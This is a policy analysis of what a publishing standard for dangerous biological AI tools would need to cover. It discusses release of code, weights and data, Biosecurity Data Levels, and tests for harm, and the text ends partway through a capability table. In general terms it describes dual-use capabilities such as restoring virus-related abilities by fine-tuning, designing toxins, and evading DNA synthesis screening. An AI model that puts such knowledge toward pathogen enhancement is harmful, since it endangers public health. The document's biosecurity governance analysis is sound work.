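# Publishing standards for potentially harmful biological algorithms: what a standard would need to specify

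## The proposal for a standard and the tools it concerns

Biological AI tools are computer models that learn from biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures, to predict or design features such as the shape of a protein, the effect of a mutation or, in a few cases, the whole genome of a virus. Biologists use them to look for drugs and develop vaccines. Some of the same abilities could help a person do serious harm, for instance by making a pathogen more dangerous. In most cases, the developers alone decide how much of a tool to release. A publishing standard would set common rules for that decision.

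The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress charged in 2022 with making recommendations on biotechnology and national security, suggested such a standard in January 2024. That month, its staff published four short white papers on "AIxBio", the commission's term for the intersection of AI and biotechnology. The fourth, *Policy Options for AIxBio*, is a two-page list of actions that Congress or federal agencies could take, from building a computing cluster for biology to running an annual intelligence assessment. One of the options is titled "Publish standards for potentially harmful algorithms".

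In a three-sentence item, the staff suggested that agencies such as the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, along with other stakeholders, could convene AI developers and scientific journals. The group would write guidance on publishing the computer code of models "that have the potential to be used for harm", and could also write guidance on guardrails (limits on what a model will do, or for whom) for publicly available AI models that "interact with biotechnology". The staff added that scientific publishers need to think carefully about what they make public.

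The staff wrote the paper with input from the commissioners and presented it as a set of ideas under consideration, not as official recommendations. As a separate option, they listed an independent group, overseen by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that would assess the risks of particular models quickly enough not to hold up innovation. They did not connect the two options, although anyone applying a publishing rule would need some such assessment to know which models it covered.

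Three sentences leave almost everything open:

- Does the standard cover only code, or also the other parts of a model? And does posting a draft paper or opening a website count as publishing?
- What gives a model "the potential to be used for harm"? Nearly any good model of biology has some.
- Harm compared with what? People can already do a good deal with older tools and published papers.
- What may a developer do with a model that falls under the standard, short of keeping it secret?
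- Who writes the rules, who reviews a given model, and at what point in its development?
- What happens to a developer or a journal that ignores them?
- How much would legitimate research lose?

Four organisations, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) among them, sent the commission a joint reply that April.

### What a biological AI tool is made of

The commission's earlier white papers, reprinted in the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024), contrast these tools with chatbots. A chatbot such as ChatGPT learns from vast amounts of text and answers in plain language. A biological design tool, the commission's name for a biological AI tool, learns from genetic sequences, microscope images or three-dimensional structures and produces a prediction or a simulation.

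Protein structure prediction is the standard harmless example. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can cheaply determine the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, but working out the shape by experiment is slow. According to the white papers, an enormous experimental effort had yielded the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while billions of sequences were known. AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, learned from solved structures how sequence relates to shape. It predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, and scientists have used it to predict hundreds of millions of structures. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also models how proteins bind to each other and to other kinds of molecules.

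Such a tool has four parts, which its developer can release together or separately. The training data are the examples the model learns from, such as the known sequences and structures used for AlphaFold. The code defines how the model is built and how it runs. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training. The interface is where a user types in a query and reads the result. Anyone with a suitable computer can copy and run the working tool if they have both the code and the weights, but the code alone is an untrained model that predicts nothing useful.

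Developers can offer hosted access, which lets others use a tool without receiving a copy of it. The weights stay on the developer's or a platform's computers, and users send queries through a web page or a programming interface (API). With open release, users can download the code, training data and weights. Many releases fall somewhere between the two. Even when developers withhold the weights, others may soon build a tool with similar capabilities. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, reports that AlphaFold 3 was followed six months later by an open-source competitor called Boltz-1.

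Structure prediction is only one kind of task. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sorts the field into eight categories:

- viral vector design (a viral vector is a modified virus that carries genes into cells, as in gene therapy)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of pathogen properties
- prediction of how pathogens interact with their hosts
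- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- design, simulation and automation of experiments

The most ambitious of these tools write DNA. Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can generate sequences a million letters long. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues also note that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental confirmation.

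Many biological algorithms need only modest computing power and open datasets, according to Zakaria. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still beat large foundation models on specific tasks. Model size and training cost, the usual proxies for danger in general-purpose AI, are therefore weak indicators of how dangerous a biological tool is.

In early 2024 the commission's staff saw no current concern about amateurs misusing biological design tools, because using one took real knowledge of both biology and computer science. They noted, however, that one company had already added a chatbot interface to a suite of such tools. The white papers' premise about the knowledge required is now dated, because general-purpose models can use these tools competently. In their review, Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's model Claude designed new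 protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) on its own, and laboratory tests supported the designs. They also find that hands-on laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier, so it is mainly the digital part of the work that has become easier.

"Biological algorithm" is a broader term than "biological AI tool" because it also covers software that predicts or designs biological properties but was not trained on data. The commission's staff used "algorithms" in their heading and "models" in the text below it, and did not say whether the two words meant the same thing.

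### Dual use

Technology is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Chan and colleagues retell the best-known case in this field, in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead and generated tens of thousands of candidates within hours. These candidates were still far from being weapons, since someone would have to make the molecules and test whether they were as toxic as predicted.

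Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a narrower category, covering legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The US government has had a policy on such research for years, and the White House released a new one in July 2026 to follow the 2024 version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the new policy applies to research that plans to create or modify a biological agent in ways that count as dangerous gain of function (roughly, giving an agent new or stronger harmful properties), including when a computer generated the design. Writing a model that could design new agents is purely computational research and remains permitted unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved.

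Government oversight therefore mostly begins when somebody plans to make what a tool has designed, usually after the developer has trained and published the tool. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) tries to close this gap with voluntary guidance for researchers. It adapts a three-phase DURC review to biological sequence models: identify the concern, weigh risks against benefits, then decide and keep reviewing.

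### How many tools exist and how they become public

Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published in 2025. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index is joint work by CLTR and RAND. Zakaria, of RAND Europe, presented the same project in January 2026 with a total of 1,131 tools, also in 76 countries, and did not explain the extra 24.

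The figure of about 1,100 tools combines 890 from a literature search, another 196 suggested by experts, and 45 from a targeted search. The team then picked out 367 with potentially frontier capabilities and cut those to 57 for close assessment. The total was fair at the time of the search but will be too low by now, since developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

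The total also depends on what one counts. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, places about 13% of its database in a mixed category for general-purpose models. This category includes both large chatbots and biology-specific models such as Evo 2. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, defines the tools as models trained on biological sequence data. Read strictly, that definition would exclude a model that learns only from microscope images.

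In Epoch AI's data, the United States and China together account for the majority of models, with the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland well behind. This is consistent with tools coming from 76 countries, because a few countries produce most of them and many others produce a handful each. The 57 closely assessed tools, at the top end, come from 24 countries, a wider spread than one might expect. The commission's examples of makers include Harvard Medical School, the University of Oxford, the government laboratory Lawrence Livermore, the software company Salesforce, and BioMap, a Chinese firm that announced a biological model with more than 100 billion parameters, or weights.

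A new tool typically becomes public in several places at about the same time. The developers post a preprint, a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. They put the code in a public repository such as GitHub, and the weights there or on a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face. A company may instead, or in addition, run the model on its own website. The journal article often comes much later. Evo 2's appeared in *Nature* in 2026, after outside researchers had retrained the downloadable model and written up their results in 2025.

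The proposal gives journals a leading part, but an editor may see a paper only after the tool has been released. Roughly four in five of the tools in Zakaria's count came from the literature search, so most of them do have papers. Some tools may never have a full paper. NTI reports that companies are increasingly building on closed datasets and keeping their most advanced capabilities inside enterprise programmes with managed access, where only approved users can use them.

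RAND and CLTR rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. Of the 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and eight of the Red tools (61.5%) were fully open-source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 61.5% figure, but it is based on only 13 tools. Availability also counted towards the rating, so the scoring method may explain some of the overlap between high concern and openness. The team chose the 57 for their capabilities, so none of these percentages can be applied to the other thousand or so tools. The same safety report cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, which is a better guide to ordinary practice and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

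### What became of the proposal

The commission (NSCEB) published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, in April 2025. A publishing standard does not appear in the table of contents or among the headline recommendations on the harms of biotechnology. In those recommendations, the commission asks Congress to direct the executive branch to advance safe, secure and responsible research, and suggests creating an entity to do this, preferably within the Department of Commerce. The entity would look for emerging risks, test for vulnerabilities, fund new biosecurity tools and modernise older safety rules. It might one day write guidance on publishing models, but the plan to bring developers and journals together is no longer a headline recommendation.

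The commission calls the government's present tools blunt and reactive, citing mainly the moratorium and the list of dangerous organisms, which works less well for new or poorly understood risks. The government has also been slow to update its policies, taking 13 years to revise its guidance on screening DNA orders and 10 to modernise its oversight of dual-use research of concern. A publishing standard built around a fixed list of models or organisms would have the same problems, probably sooner, because new tools appear so quickly.

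The final report leans towards more data sharing. The commission wants NIST to define "AI-ready" biological data, with access through an API within a year of collection, and wants the Department of Energy to build a single entry point to high-quality datasets. It also asks for safeguards in proportion to the sensitivity of the data, but it defines "sensitive biological data" in terms of privacy, as data that could identify a person or a group. A dataset of dangerous viral sequences would not meet that definition.

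No US agency appears to have issued the standard since. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that Congress had enacted no law giving agencies broad authority over AI or its use in biology. The newest federal measure it describes is the White House policy of 5 November 2026 on screening DNA orders, which requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools.

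There is more activity outside government, all of it voluntary or still at the proposal stage. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* presents a framework that restricts access to a tool more tightly as its risk rises. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a brief in July 2026 on which biological tools deserve attention, and largely excluded those used for defence or routine analysis. The newest work, Lee's *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), is a RAND report that pairs hazardous capabilities with "if-then" policy responses, which follow when tools cross given thresholds. Developers and governments have not yet agreed on the thresholds, and Chan and colleagues list the lack of standard thresholds as a current gap on the developers' side.

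## What the standard covers and what counts as publishing

The commission's staff proposed guidance on publishing "the computer code" of potentially harmful models. Code does less on its own than any other part of a biological AI tool. A developer could follow such guidance and still release a hazardous tool, for instance by posting the weights with a paper that describes the design well enough for others to rewrite the code.

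*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for NTI by Carter and Butchello (2026), considers code, training data and weights separately. The code contains the developers' advances in modelling, and Carter and Butchello think access to it alone may be enough to judge a contribution to the field, as a journal must. Using the tool requires more than the code.

### What each object enables

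Carter and Butchello write that a technically competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can create a model that performs as well as the original. They add that a developer can still limit access by releasing only the code and data if training costs more than most users can pay.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, shows roughly what rebuilding takes. According to *ScaleFold* (2024), DeepMind did not release the training code. An academic project called OpenFold wrote its own. *OpenProteinSet* (2023) describes how the team followed the training procedure in the supplement to the AlphaFold 2 paper, using open data and a cluster of 44 high-end AI chips (A100s). Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that OpenFold needed millions of dollars' worth of computing and turned to drug companies for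 it.

A rough copy takes much less training. The OpenFold team found that the model reaches as much as 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time. The *ScaleFold* team later cut the initial training to 10 hours, partly by letting more chips share the work. However, the OpenFold team used DeepMind's own weights to generate some of the training examples, because training everything from scratch would have cost too much, so OpenFold was not rebuilt from code and data alone.

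Boltz-1, the open competitor to AlphaFold 3, is better evidence that a paper can be enough to replicate a tool. Google DeepMind at first published AlphaFold 3 without its code, so the MIT group that built Boltz-1 started from the published approach. The work took four months, according to MIT News, and Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues report accuracy at the level of AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1 was not the first replication, as the MIT Jameel Clinic compares it with an earlier one, Chai-1. But its developers were specialists in a field with a large public archive of solved structures. A paper about a tool trained on private data would help its readers much less.

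Running a tool from its weights and code takes far less computing power than training it. One of the Boltz-1 developers told Lab Manager that graphics chips with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory can handle most inputs. A user who has the full model can also remove built-in safeguards, train it further and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back.

Outputs are easy to overlook because they are not software. Someone who has a list of designed sequences does not need the tool that produced them. Outputs can also help to train a rival model, as DeepMind's did for OpenFold. Some developers already set separate terms for outputs. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how consistently AlphaFold 3 runs on different chips, came out in November with its code under a permissive licence and its inputs under another open licence, but with the model's outputs restricted to non-commercial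 use. The release left out the weights, which are available only from DeepMind. Biosecurity can also be the reason for such terms. Carter and Butchello describe how Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, set up tiered access to some data and tools from a study of weaknesses in synthesis screening.

A fine-tuned descendant, made by training a released model further, can have abilities that the original lacked. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect human cells out of its training data, which made it worse at tasks involving those viruses. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that some of them trained the model further on data of the excluded kind, and that it then did better at such tasks. A descendant may therefore deserve a higher risk level than its parent, and its maker often has no connection to the original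 developers. The standard should treat it as a new tool with its own publisher.

Even this list of objects is incomplete. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, note that a worrying capability may sit in a plug-in, or in an agent workflow that joins literature search, sequence interpretation and experimental planning. The standard should probably cover the working capability that an outsider could assemble from a release and what is already public. Suppose a team posts its code in spring and its training data in autumn. Neither release looks worrying on its own, but the second completes the tool, so the team should assess it as a release of the whole tool.

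This unit is harder to apply than a list of files because no developer can track everything others have released. A fair rule would hold developers responsible for combinations with their own earlier releases and with resources cited in their paper or documentation. Journals are used to handling the parts separately. For example, when data are sensitive but code is not, PLOS expects authors to share the code along with simulated data.

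### A definition of publishing

Gitter (2025), in *Disseminating biological AI models*, slides for a National Academies workshop that April, lists where developers put all this. Software can go out as source code, an executable program, a web server, an API or a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Weights go to Hugging Face, Zenodo, GitHub, Google Drive, custom websites and even torrents. A definition that named venues would miss some from the start, so it is better to go by who gains access:

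> A developer publishes an object by letting anyone outside the development team obtain or use it, except named people who are helping to build or check the tool and have agreed not to pass the object on.

The definition applies to each object separately, as soon as it becomes available. Calling an object published means only that the standard applies to it. It does not imply that the developer did wrong or that anyone has to review the object at length. The standard should require almost nothing for a harmless tool.

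Under this definition, a journal article publishes its text and everything in its supplement. Sending the manuscript to peer reviewers is not publishing, because they are named people checking the work in confidence. Posting a preprint is publishing, so a paper that first appears as a preprint is published on the preprint's date. This matters because the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that workshop participants saw preprint servers as fast and lacking clear guidelines for assessing risk.

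Uploading a tool to a public repository counts as publishing, but storing it in a private repository that only the team can open does not. Many cases fall in between, such as letting anyone who fills in a form download the weights. This is publishing under conditions, and whether the conditions are strict enough should depend on the tool's risk level.

A company that only announces a model in a blog post and shows a few charts has published very little. If the post links to the model's weights, the company has published them without involving an editor. Gitter told the workshop that many developers don't care about publications and "have completely sidestepped this entire process".

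Hosted access is the most debatable case. The definition covers it by including "the use of it", because otherwise a company could offer a dangerous design tool to the whole world through a web page and remain outside the standard. There is a good argument for counting only the handing over of copies as publishing, since the developer of a hosted tool can still watch for odd patterns of use, tighten the rules or switch the tool off. As one participant in the workshop noted, a developer can always revisit a decision to withhold something but can never reverse open dissemination. The rules for each risk level can therefore be more lenient about hosted access than about copies. Carter and Butchello do roughly this, accepting lighter checks on users when the developer keeps the weights.

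Sharing material with one collaborator counts as publishing unless the collaborator has agreed not to pass it on, since they could otherwise upload everything the next day. For most tools, a sentence in the email would be enough for this agreement, though scientists who email each other code all the time may find the requirement fussy.

Larger private releases are a bigger problem for the exception. Trump and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave an unreleased model that finds software vulnerabilities to about 50 partners, and later to about 150 more organisations. All the recipients were named, and presumably all had signed an agreement. If a biological tool went to 200 organisations like this, few people would call it sharing with collaborators. The words "helping to build or check the tool" are meant to exclude such programmes, though a company could argue that its early customers are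 all testers. A cap on the number of recipients would prevent this, but the cap would be arbitrary.

Some participants in the workshop thought the venue changes the risk. They saw code repositories as especially "viral", because anyone can copy a project and build on it, and thought journals were safer because they have editors and reviewers. Others replied that much of the code in repositories is messy and hard to run, and one saw more danger in containers and ready-to-run programs. These differences affect how many people get a working tool, so a risk assessment should include them. But they are a poor basis for deciding what counts as publishing, since the same weights have the same capabilities wherever they were released.

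### The Biosecurity Data Levels

Public training data made structure prediction tools possible. Where data are scarce, controlling them might matter more than controlling the tool. In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* a system for controlling such data, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

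Each level covers data that could teach an AI model certain things, and the restrictions build up from one level to the next.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed access, with logs of use and limits on bulk downloads |
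| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, environmental stability and evasion of detection, in virus families likely to be able to cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities, hardware keys and watermarked data |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use; work inside a secure environment |
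| BDL-4 | Enhancement of transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion beyond known natural strains, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance; a secure environment with the closest monitoring |

Plain sequences and structures are classed as BDL-1. Data usually get a higher level when they link a sequence to its function, for example through laboratory measurements of many variants. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the write-up of an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates that the extra restrictions would apply to about 1% of data.

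The secure environments at the top two levels are "trusted research environments", which already exist for health records. Approved researchers bring their code to the data, and only checked results leave. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar researchers from taking out the raw weights of models trained there on highly hazardous data. A dataset's level would then limit what anyone could publish about a model trained on it.

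The proposal covers only newly created data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who has worked on managed access with NTI, argues that removing data already online is unlikely to work and could harm research and public health systems that depend on them. Yassif adds that controls on new data could still make a difference because most of the data that future models will need do not exist yet.

Several arguments favour placing controls on data. Leaving virus data out of the training of Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 made both worse at virus-related tasks, so at least some capabilities depend on particular data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological tools will continue to need large datasets. Computing power and programming skill are now widely available, whereas producing biological data takes money and laboratory expertise. If a developer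 leaves out hazardous data that stay online, others can train the released model on them, a problem that Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) also raises. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good control of the data would also make it safer to release models openly, because people seeking to misuse them would lack the data for fine-tuning. If this is right, restricting a small amount of data could spare developers many restrictions on tools.

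How much this achieves depends on the proposal's stated assumption that a model needs data closely related to the capability in question, especially measurements of what viruses do. The proposal concedes that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if large models generalised well from such limited data. Trump and colleagues suspect that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also contribute to advanced capabilities. Yassif says it is an open question how broad the controls need to be. If the controls had to reach far beyond human viruses, the 1% figure would no longer hold, and the proposal would lose much of its appeal.

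Limiting the levels to new data also has a drawback, because much of the data BDL-1 describes is already public and would stay public. The levels would therefore do little to stop someone from fine-tuning an existing model on existing sequences for harmful use, and the case for them depends on new data being considerably more informative than old data.

The definitions are also still too vague to apply, so two careful researchers could put the same dataset at different levels. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US dual-use policies for asking scientists what results are "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They know that this is a first draft, and they want an expert board to turn it into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities.

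Outbreaks are another difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, considers how this exception would have worked in early 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January, and within weeks groups around the world were studying how it binds to human cells, work that produces data that might fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Vaccine makers were using such results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The post supports the proposal but calls for an exception that does not depend on deliberation. An automatic exception would be fast enough, but it would allow access to data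 on a new virus when people knew least about it.

A publishing standard should grade a training dataset separately, even when it is released with a model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, calls the data levels and NTI's framework complementary, because the levels govern what tools can learn from and the framework governs who can use them. Developers could use the levels as a rough guide now. Data that clearly belong at BDL-0 need no further thought, but someone with biosecurity expertise should look at data that might belong at BDL-3 or BDL-4 before they go online.

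### Software without machine learning

Biologists also use many software tools that are not trained on data. Some compare sequences across species to find the parts that evolution has conserved, which are often important. At the April 2025 workshop, someone asked whether such tools need their own framework. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience replied that they probably raise many of the same problems as AI models. Yassif and Gitter agreed and thought the tools should get the same careful review. Gitter added that conservation tools can still perform about as well as AI on certain tasks, such as predicting the traits of viruses.

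This is a strong reason to include them. If two programs give equally useful answers to the same question, it makes little sense for a rule to cover only the one that uses a neural network. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026), in *From capability uplift to capability governance*, argue more generally that rules should follow capabilities, because labels such as "AI" and "foundation model" are too broad to be useful. The commission's heading did say "algorithms", and its focus on code is right for conventional software, where the code is usually the working tool.

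On the other hand, much of this software has circulated for years, and nobody can withdraw it now. Most of it is harmless, yet its authors would have to read a standard that wasn't meant for them. AI tools have received the attention because, as Gitter said, they are driving many of the advances.

These are objections to reviewing everything, and the standard can meet them without exempting conventional software. It should cover any new release that predicts or designs biological properties, whatever the method, but not existing software. The first question, on risk level, would then screen out most conventional programs. I expect the extra work to be small, though nobody seems to have counted how many programs would still need review.

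### General-purpose chatbots

The commission's phrase about public models that "interact with biotechnology", read literally, includes every large chatbot, since all of them answer questions about biology.

The case for including chatbots has become stronger since 2024. Yassif expects biological models to become much easier for non-experts to use as they converge with language models and agents. Luhachack and colleagues think the most consequential change comes from combining a model with an agent, a remotely operated laboratory and permissive access to data, more than from any one of these. A standard that covered only the biological model would miss that combination. It would also leave chatbots under rules that, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard, depend too much on companies' voluntary restraint.

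However, a publishing standard for biological tools is poorly suited to chatbots. Chatbot makers have to assess the whole product for cyberattacks, fraud and many other risks besides biological ones. Journals have no influence on when a company releases a chatbot. The risk is also partly different, since a chatbot can explain and troubleshoot without designing anything. Pannu told Axios that the concern behind the data proposal is models trained on DNA, much as chatbots are trained on text, rather than off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

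The better boundary is between general models, such as chatbots, which the standard should leave out, and what people build from them. If someone trains a general model further on biological data to predict or design biological properties, it becomes a biological AI tool, and the standard should cover it. The standard should also cover plug-ins and agent workflows that let a chatbot operate a covered tool, because they change who can use that tool. Under any interpretation, it should cover Evo 2, which Epoch AI classifies with general-purpose models.

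This leaves a gap, because a chatbot that became good at biological design through general training alone would fall outside the standard, however capable it was. OpenAI already offers life-science capabilities to selected partners through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, on terms it sets itself. The standard could narrow the gap by covering any general model that its developer offers specifically for biological prediction or design. It still could not cover a model whose developer never mentions biology, where only rules on general-purpose AI would help.

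## What makes an algorithm potentially harmful

Two reviewers could read the commission's phrase "the potential to be used for harm" very differently. A standard needs a test that both would apply in the same way when working independently with the same information.

The candidates are the computing power that went into training, a list of dangerous agents (pathogens and toxins), the type of training data, the developer's purpose, and what the tool can do. Four example tools, all from Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI, show how far apart the answers can be:

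- An interaction predictor, trained on protein sequences and structures, predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules.
- A broad genome model has learned from a huge variety of sequences across many kinds of life. Nobody has tested its results in a laboratory.
- A gene-therapy model has learned from the genomes of an adeno-associated virus (AAV), which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. It designs variants that can evade existing immunity, so that the treatment could also work in people who already have antibodies to the virus. It is unlikely to work for other viruses.
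- A pathogen model has learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and its developers validated it with new experiments on what different variants do.

Carter and Butchello wrote one example for each of their four risk levels, so it is no credit to their framework that it separates them neatly. The examples are more useful for finding faults in the other tests. This is how each test would probably classify them:

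| Test | Interaction predictor | Broad genome model | Gene-therapy model | Pathogen model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training used more than 10²³ operations | Probably not | Yes, if it is the size of Evo 2 | Probably not | Probably not |
| Models a listed agent | No | Unclear | No | Yes, if the pathogen is on the list |
| Hazardous training data | No | Depends on which viruses the developers left out | Slightly | Yes |
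| Harmful purpose | No | No | No | No |
| Capability of concern | Arguable | Unproven | Yes, but in a harmless virus | Yes |
| NTI's risk level | 1 (very low) | 2 (low) | 3 (medium) | 4 (high) |

### Computing power

The US executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers to notify the Department of Commerce of any model trained primarily on biological sequence data using more than 10²³ operations, or individual calculations (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*). The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

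Few tests would give more consistent results than this one. Two reviewers who know the details of a training run will get the same number, and the developers can estimate that number before the run starts.

The computing threshold is a weak guide to danger, though. The computing power used to train a chatbot strongly predicts what it can do, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats it as an open question whether the same holds for biological tools. Among the four examples, only the broad genome model is likely to cross the threshold, as Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 did. The pathogen model probably needed much less computing, because laboratory measurements of pathogen variants are scarce and training on a small dataset takes little. The threshold would therefore catch a tool that NTI places at its second-lowest level and miss the one it places at the highest.

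Fine-tuning also complicates a computing threshold. Suppose a team adapts Evo 2 to a new purpose with a day of extra training. Counting the computing used to train Evo 2 would put every adaptation over the threshold, including one for wheat breeding, while counting only the extra training would leave nearly all of them under it, including one for a dangerous virus.

The executive order used the computing-power threshold only to decide who had to report, so a developer whose harmless tool crossed it just had some extra paperwork. Using such a threshold in a publishing standard could prevent a harmless tool from being released openly, and computing power is too weak an indicator of potential harm to justify that restriction.

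### Lists of dangerous agents

Many biosecurity rules rely on lists of named pathogens. A publishing standard could likewise treat a tool as potentially harmful if it models a listed pathogen.

Pannu and colleagues argue against using lists to evaluate AI, though they accept that lists make rules clear and easy to follow, and would keep them for controlling access to whole organisms. Biologists increasingly take parts from different organisms to give an organism new traits, so the dangerous part may come from something that isn't on any list. A list can also give people a false sense of security and stop them from looking for new risks. Several National Academies panels reached similar conclusions about laboratory research long before these tools existed. In 2024, the US government's biosecurity advisory board also recommended asking whether an experiment involves risky characteristics, instead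 of which pathogen it uses.

A list would cover the pathogen model as long as its pathogen is listed. A virus that emerged last month would not be, and the US government has taken a decade or more to update comparable policies. The list would not cover the gene-therapy model, because AAV is not known to cause disease. The broad genome model is hard to classify because its training data may include listed pathogens among thousands of other organisms. If that is enough to make a tool potentially harmful, the list would also cover a program that helps hospitals recognise a listed virus in a blood sample. A list therefore misses tools for new or modified agents and catches defensive tools for listed ones.

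### Training data

A standard could also give a dataset's grade to every model trained on it, for instance using the Biosecurity Data Levels. This rule grades the interaction predictor and the pathogen model sensibly, and developers can work out a model's grade from its data before they spend anything on training.

How harmful a broad genome model could be depends heavily on which data its developers left out, and others can add those data back. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an early genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. Within a few weeks, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on a dataset of such viruses. In the later case of Evo 2, researchers added back data on 110 viruses that infect humans. According to Chan and colleagues,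 this gave the model a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the COVID-19 virus. Leaving out the data therefore did not prevent the capability, though the result was not an expert tool.

Training data show what a model could have learned, but not how well it learned it. A standard that restricts models based on their training data would therefore place the same restrictions on a poor model trained on hazardous data as on an excellent one.

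Reviewers also need to see the data, or at least an honest description of them. NTI reports that some companies build on closed datasets. For those companies, the test would rely on their own declaration, which nobody else could check.

### The developer's purpose

All four examples have a legitimate purpose and would pass a test of purpose, but that test does not rule out misuse. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper on reviewing such models before release, describes a model that can design antibodies to treat influenza but could also be misused to improve how viral proteins bind to the cells they infect.

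A developer's purpose is a less useful test of potential harm for algorithms than a scientist's purpose is for laboratory research. Oversight of experiments has long considered whether scientists intend, for example, to make a pathogen spread more easily, and the scientists who plan an experiment also decide what happens in it. Developers have no such control over a downloadable tool, and their intentions are a poor guide to what strangers will do with it. Pannu and colleagues (2024) propose assessing whether a model makes large-scale harm more likely "regardless of human intent".

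A statement of purpose is still easy to write and sometimes revealing. The gene-therapy model's developers would say openly that it designs viruses to evade immunity, which is reason enough for a reviewer to look more closely. But a vague or harmless description should not exempt a tool from closer review, or developers would soon learn to write vague descriptions.

### What the tool can do

Pannu and colleagues propose starting from capabilities. They took the kinds of experiment that the May 2024 US policy on dual-use research singled out for risk assessment and worked out which AI capabilities would correspond to each. The policy covered dual-use research of concern (Category 1) and research on pathogens with pandemic potential (Category 2).

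| Experimental outcome in the 2024 policy | Corresponding capability, in general terms |
|---|---|
| **Category 1** | |
| A pathogen spreads more easily within or between species | Designing or modelling changes that affect spread |
| A pathogen causes worse disease, or a harmless microbe becomes harmful | Designing or modelling changes that affect severity |
| A toxin becomes more toxic, or a new toxin results | Designing toxic molecules or proteins |
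| A pathogen or toxin lasts longer in the environment or disperses more easily | Modelling or designing stability; forecasting how an epidemic would spread from the pathogen's genome |
| A pathogen or toxin affects different species or tissues | Designing changes in host range |
| Standard methods no longer detect a pathogen or toxin well | Designing sequences that diagnostics or synthesis screening would not recognise |
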